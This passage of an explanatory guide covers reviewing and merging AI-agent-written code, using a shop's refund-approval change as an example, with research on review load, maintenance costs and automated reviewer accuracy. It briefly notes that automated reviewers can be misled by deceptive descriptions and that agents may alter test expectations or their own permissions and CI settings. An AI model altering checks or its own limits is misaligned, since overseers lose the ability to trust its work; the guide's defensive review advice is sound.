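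A second reviewer can still help. Osmani cites an internal Anthropic test in which a separate grader, working from written criteria, raised success at generating structured files by 10 points in the best case.

Withholding the first agent's explanation removes one source of shared mistakes, but a reviewer that sees only the changed lines can't notice a problem elsewhere, as with `urlize`. For the refund work, the owner could give a second model her criteria and the whole project, and ask it for a specific order on which the change breaks a criterion. If it suggests an order with 150 euros already refunded as store credit and a new card refund of 100 euros, she can run that case in the test shop. She can then use the shop's policy and the payment provider's records to decide which model is right, so it doesn't matter how similar they are.

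## Reviewing and merging the change

Whatever checks the shop owner has run, somebody still has to decide whether the change goes into the shop. That reviewer needs more than the changed lines and a passing test run. A useful description of the refund change might look like this:

```
Task      Manager approval when refunds on one order exceed
          200 euros. Criteria: docs/refund-criteria.md
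Change    refunds.py and approval page, 84 lines
Tests     pytest tests/    212 passed at commit 4f2a91c
          pytest e2e/      6 passed, provider's test account
Altered   test_order_summary: a refund of 250 euros now shows
          "waiting", not "refunded". Reason: criterion 4
Deleted   None
Doubts    The policy doesn't mention store credit.
          The code doesn't count it.
```

The reviewer can use the commit identifier and the commands to repeat the tests on the same code. The line on doubts may save her the most time, because the store credit gap is hard to find by reading the change.

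The agent can write this description, but the reviewer should check it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that automated reviewers sometimes trusted misleading descriptions and code comments, and a person in a hurry can do the same. Git can list the altered tests without the agent's help:

```
git diff --name-status --diff-filter=MDR main...HEAD -- tests/
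```

This command names every test file that the change modifies, deletes or renames.

### What to inspect first

Before reading the code, the reviewer should check any expected values the agent changed in the tests. If one of those changes is wrong, a passing test suite is weak evidence that the code is correct. Here she would look up criterion 4 and confirm that a refund of 250 euros should wait for a manager.

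Next, she can check behaviour by trying a few cases from the criteria in the test shop and searching for other code that uses the results of the changed functions. She should review structure last, since the agent may have to rewrite code that behaves wrongly. Structure still matters, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected many working changes because of poor code. Error handling and input checks deserve particular attention. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared agent and human versions of the same code and found that differences in these two areas predicted later failures better than the usual complexity measures did.

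Some changes always need a person, however small they are:

- changed expected values in existing tests, and deleted tests;
- code that moves money, grants permissions or handles personal data;
- changes to stored data that nobody can undo later;
- changes to the agent's own limits, such as its permissions or the settings for continuous integration;
- new packages from outside the project.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. The code stores the refund limit as 20000 cents, and one extra zero would let employees refund up to 2,000 euros without a manager's approval, instead of 200.

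### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose a developer reviews ten pull requests a day and spends 30 minutes on each, which takes five hours. If the number of pull requests rises to 2.09 times that, reviewing them all as carefully takes about 10.5 hours. To stay within five hours, she has to cut each review to about 14 minutes or leave more than half of the pull requests unread.

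The factor of 2.09 comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
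| Pull requests with any human review (percent) | 89 | 68 |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in a review (percent) | about 39 | about 21 |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review (percent) | about 19 | about 84 |
| Pull requests merged (percent) | 91 | 85 |

The company's total volume rose 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra work was therefore approved without comment or received no human review.

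AI explains only part of the increase in output. After adjusting for changes that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.46 to AI use. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new code repositories, so other companies would probably see a smaller increase.

People seem to be reviewing changes less closely elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. It reports that human comments per thousand changed lines fell for all pull requests, with or without detectable AI use. In open source, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79.0 percent of merged pull requests in which people worked with AI.

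### What a flat revert rate shows

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests after the increase in volume. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work. He et al. reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since developers would have had to revert more changes if lighter review had let many obviously broken ones through.

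But repair work can grow even when the revert rate stays flat. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so the number of reverts grew but their share fell. A delay between merging and reverting also lowers the share when the number of merges is growing. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in January and 2,000 in April, and always reverts 2 percent of its changes three months later. The 20 reverts in April are 1 percent of that month's changes.

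Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody notices or that someone fixes with a new change. If employees can split refunds to avoid needing the manager's approval, no error appears, and the developer who eventually finds the gap will probably add a check instead of reverting the whole feature. Code that works but is hard to change doesn't get reverted either.

### What agent-written code costs later

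An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted the Cursor editor with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30 percent and code complexity by 41 percent, and both increases lasted. The adopters had started using Cursor by March 2025, soon after its agent mode became the default, so the results may not hold for current agents.

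People seem to do most of the later work on agent-written code. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed 508 files written by agents and 508 written by people in 100 projects for at least six months. People made 83 percent of the later commits to the agents' files. The true share of unaided human work is probably lower, because the researchers identified agents by their account names and would have missed agent work committed under a developer's name.

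The agents' files changed less often, and a smaller share of the changes were bug fixes. This could mean the code was good, but Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may be avoiding code they don't understand, or that some of it may be unused.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects. They found no clear difference in how often agent and human lines changed overall, but bug fixes changed agent lines at a 49 percent higher rate (95 percent interval 5 to 112 percent). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agent lines and 2.7 percent of human lines.

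That result may depend on how a study decides which commits are repairs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied Xia and Miller's design to other data and found that the difference in repairs depended on the method used to sort the commits. People made most of the changes to agent code under every method the study tried.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because they can give developers or agents the same follow-up task on different code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), the only randomised study with people, had developers extend a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. Other developers were then randomly assigned one of the resulting versions to extend without AI. The 151 participants across both stages were nearly all professionals. The second group took about as long, and produced code of similar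 quality, whether or not the original developer had used AI. This is reassuring about AI-assisted code, but the study took place in late 2024, and the original developers still wrote much of the code themselves.

Two experiments with agents as the later developers give a less favourable picture:

- Patel and colleagues had agents solve the same tasks on human code and on agent code that passed the same existing tests. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents solved fewer tasks on agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They ran each combination only once per task, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.
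- Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, had agents carry out three changes in a row. On the later changes, agents solved 5.6 points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier work than when they built on the developers'. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the tests for the earlier changes and hadn't already solved the next task.

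The studies disagree on whether agent code that passes its tests is harder to build on. Reviewers can still take a simple rule from Pan and colleagues' result, which is never to assume that someone will fix a failing older test after the change is merged. The rule won't catch everything, because the agents in that experiment couldn't see the tests they had failed.

### How much automated reviewers find

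Yang and colleagues tested automated reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, included the bug among its five most serious findings in 71.9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7 percent.

In half of the cases, human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge, and Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of those bugs. The others had got past whatever review the project did and came to light only after the merge. Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of these, which is a strong result. Performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 further tasks from private company code, where reviewers more often needed to know about the rest of the system. Large, mixed pull requests were also harder.

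Systems built on older models did much worse on another benchmark. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best of nine systems detected about a third of the known defects in 174 Python pull requests, though some systems received only the changed lines. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that review agents, including Claude Code and Codex, found about 40 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

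These detection rates don't count false alarms. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, an agent can report one real bug and four false ones without losing points. Pereira and colleagues also used language models to judge how many comments were useful. By that measure, 78.0 percent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1 percent of the known defects. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

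Even good comments take time to read. If an automated reviewer leaves five comments on each of 21 pull requests a day, and a developer spends two minutes on each comment, reading them takes three and a half hours a day. Limiting the reviewer to one or two serious findings would reduce that time but would mean missing some bugs.

The Claude Code team relies heavily on Claude's own reviews, but Osmani doesn't say how often those reviews miss faults or how often a person also reviews the same change. The team's practice is therefore weak evidence that other teams can do without human reviewers.

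### Whether low-risk changes need a person

The best argument for dropping human review of low-risk changes is that much of it has become a formality. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests got a human approval without a comment. Such an approval causes delay and may involve very little checking. By the end of the study, about a third of pull requests had no human review, yet reverts and quick fixes had not risen sharply. Automated reviewers can also find many bugs that people miss, and they are improving quickly.

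Xia and Miller found that lines written by agents were changed more often, relative to human-written lines, in projects that merged more work without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with an increase of about 6 percent. The evidence is modest, since the result is barely statistically significant and the measure counts every later change, including improvements. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

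Another reason to keep human review is that the best automated reviewer still missed 28 percent of the known bugs. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use such tools to assist reviewers rather than to decide what to merge. People also do most of the later maintenance, and review is one of the few times they learn how new code works.

Neither side has an experiment that randomly assigned changes to human or automated review. Until one exists, a narrow exemption seems reasonable for changes where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, such as spelling corrections on the shop's help pages. The owner should define the exempt files herself, because an agent that misunderstands a change will also misjudge its risk.

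She should also have someone check a random sample of the exempt changes. If 2 percent are faulty, a sample of 20 has only a 33 percent chance of containing a faulty one, while a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance. A small team would need several months of samples to conclude that the exemption is safe.

### Who signs, and how to undo the change

The person who approves the merge should answer for it, whoever or whatever wrote the code. An agent can't explain to a customer why her refund arrived twice, or pay for the mistake. Many open-source projects already ask contributors to sign each commit with a line that certifies their right to submit the code. The shop could use the same line for responsibility and add another to disclose the agent:

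```
Co-authored-by: Coding Agent 2.1 <agent@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Anna Weber <anna@example.com>
```

The company in He and colleagues' study labels agents' pull requests "created-by-ai". Elsewhere, researchers such as Milanese and colleagues have to infer an agent's involvement from traces that don't show which parts of the work it did. A project that wants reliable records should state when contributors must disclose an agent and ask for its name and version. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differed more from one another than from people, so "AI" alone is too coarse a label.

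After the merge, the owner can release the change in stages. A switch in the code, often called a feature flag, sends only some employees to the new version:

```python
if user in REFUND_PILOT:
    return new_refund(order, amount, user)
return old_refund(order, amount, user)
```

One employee might use the changed software for two days, then a tenth of the staff, then everyone. At each stage, someone compares the shop's refunds with the payment provider's records. The owner should decide in advance what will stop the release, such as a single mismatched refund.

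Staged release limits the damage from a fault but is slow to reveal rare ones. Suppose the shop makes 60 refunds a day and the new code handles six of them. The new code would have to run for about 100 days, or 600 refunds, to give a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one refund in 200. The tests at known limits still have to find such faults before release.

The owner withdraws the change by emptying `REFUND_PILOT`, and a developer can then revert the code in Git. Neither step recovers money the shop has already paid out. Some orders may be waiting for a manager's approval, a state the old code doesn't recognise. Before the first employee uses the new version, someone should put an order into that state in the test shop, switch back to the old code, and check that the customer can still get her refund.
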